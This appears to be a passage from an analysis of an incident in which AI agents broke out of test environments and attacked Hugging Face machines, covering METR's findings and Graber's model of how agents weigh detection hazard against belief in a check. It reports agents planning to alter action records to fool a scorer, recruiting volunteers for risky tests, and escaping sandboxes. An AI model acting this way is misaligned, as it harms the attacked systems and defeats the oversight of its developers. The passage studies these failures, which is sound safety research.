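The agents did weigh some risks. One considered an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after deciding that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's task. Any agent that wanted to pass would have dropped it, whatever its attitude to risk.

Another agent volunteered for a dangerous test, and its run appears to have ended permanently. Other agents quickly warned the board not to repeat the test, and METR reports that they became much more cautious about similar ones.

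Agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little running time left or no longer expected a good score. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated, then agreed because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". These agents took risks because they thought they had little to lose, or because the results might help hundreds of others.

The agents seem to have worried much less about people than about the automated scorer. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer. The agents often wrote these plans openly in their reasoning, where a checker with the full transcript could have read them. METR suggests that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning.

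Some agents had ethical doubts. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the attacking agent had behaved "somewhat cautiously". But an agent can be careful not to cause damage without being afraid of getting caught.

On balance, this evidence fits low perceived hazard better than a liking for risk, since the agents avoided some dangers they could see and aimed their concealment at a scorer. The evidence is weak, though, because agents may not write down everything that affects their choices. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

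If the agents expected little intervention from people, they were right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Greenblatt's argument for models that gamble depends on people responding to early misconduct, and in this case they did not respond in time to prevent a serious attack. Monitoring may work better in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

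### How far to trust the model

Graber's paper is a preprint dated 2 October 2026 and has apparently not yet been peer reviewed. It covers one incident, and Graber revised the model several times to fit it. The first version had five adjustable parameters but matched the growth in attackers worse than a simple S-shaped curve with three.

The fit improved greatly once Graber supplied the times of the real discoveries and let agents differ in how strongly they believed in the check. The best versions matched five of the six features Graber had chosen to test, including the 32-hour plateau, but still predicted too few attackers towards the end. Graber acknowledges that one of these versions is not really a game, because its agents don't affect each other.

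The threshold follows mathematically from the assumptions, so it doesn't depend on this fit. It is less certain that the real agents reasoned this way. Several combinations of belief and hazard would produce similar attacks, because an agent with a weak belief in the check and little fear of getting caught can behave like one with a strong belief and more fear. The best-fitting versions imply that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of the check and a tenth to a fifth hardly believed in it. Researchers could test this against the agents' written reasoning, but the published data on individual agents contain only times.

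Agents in Graber's model also never change their estimate of the hazard, but real agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would probably lower theirs. In the earlier example, an agent that is 15% sure of the check holds back when the perceived hazard is 1. If watching the others halved its estimate to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%, and the agent would attack even though the developer's real ability to catch it had not changed.
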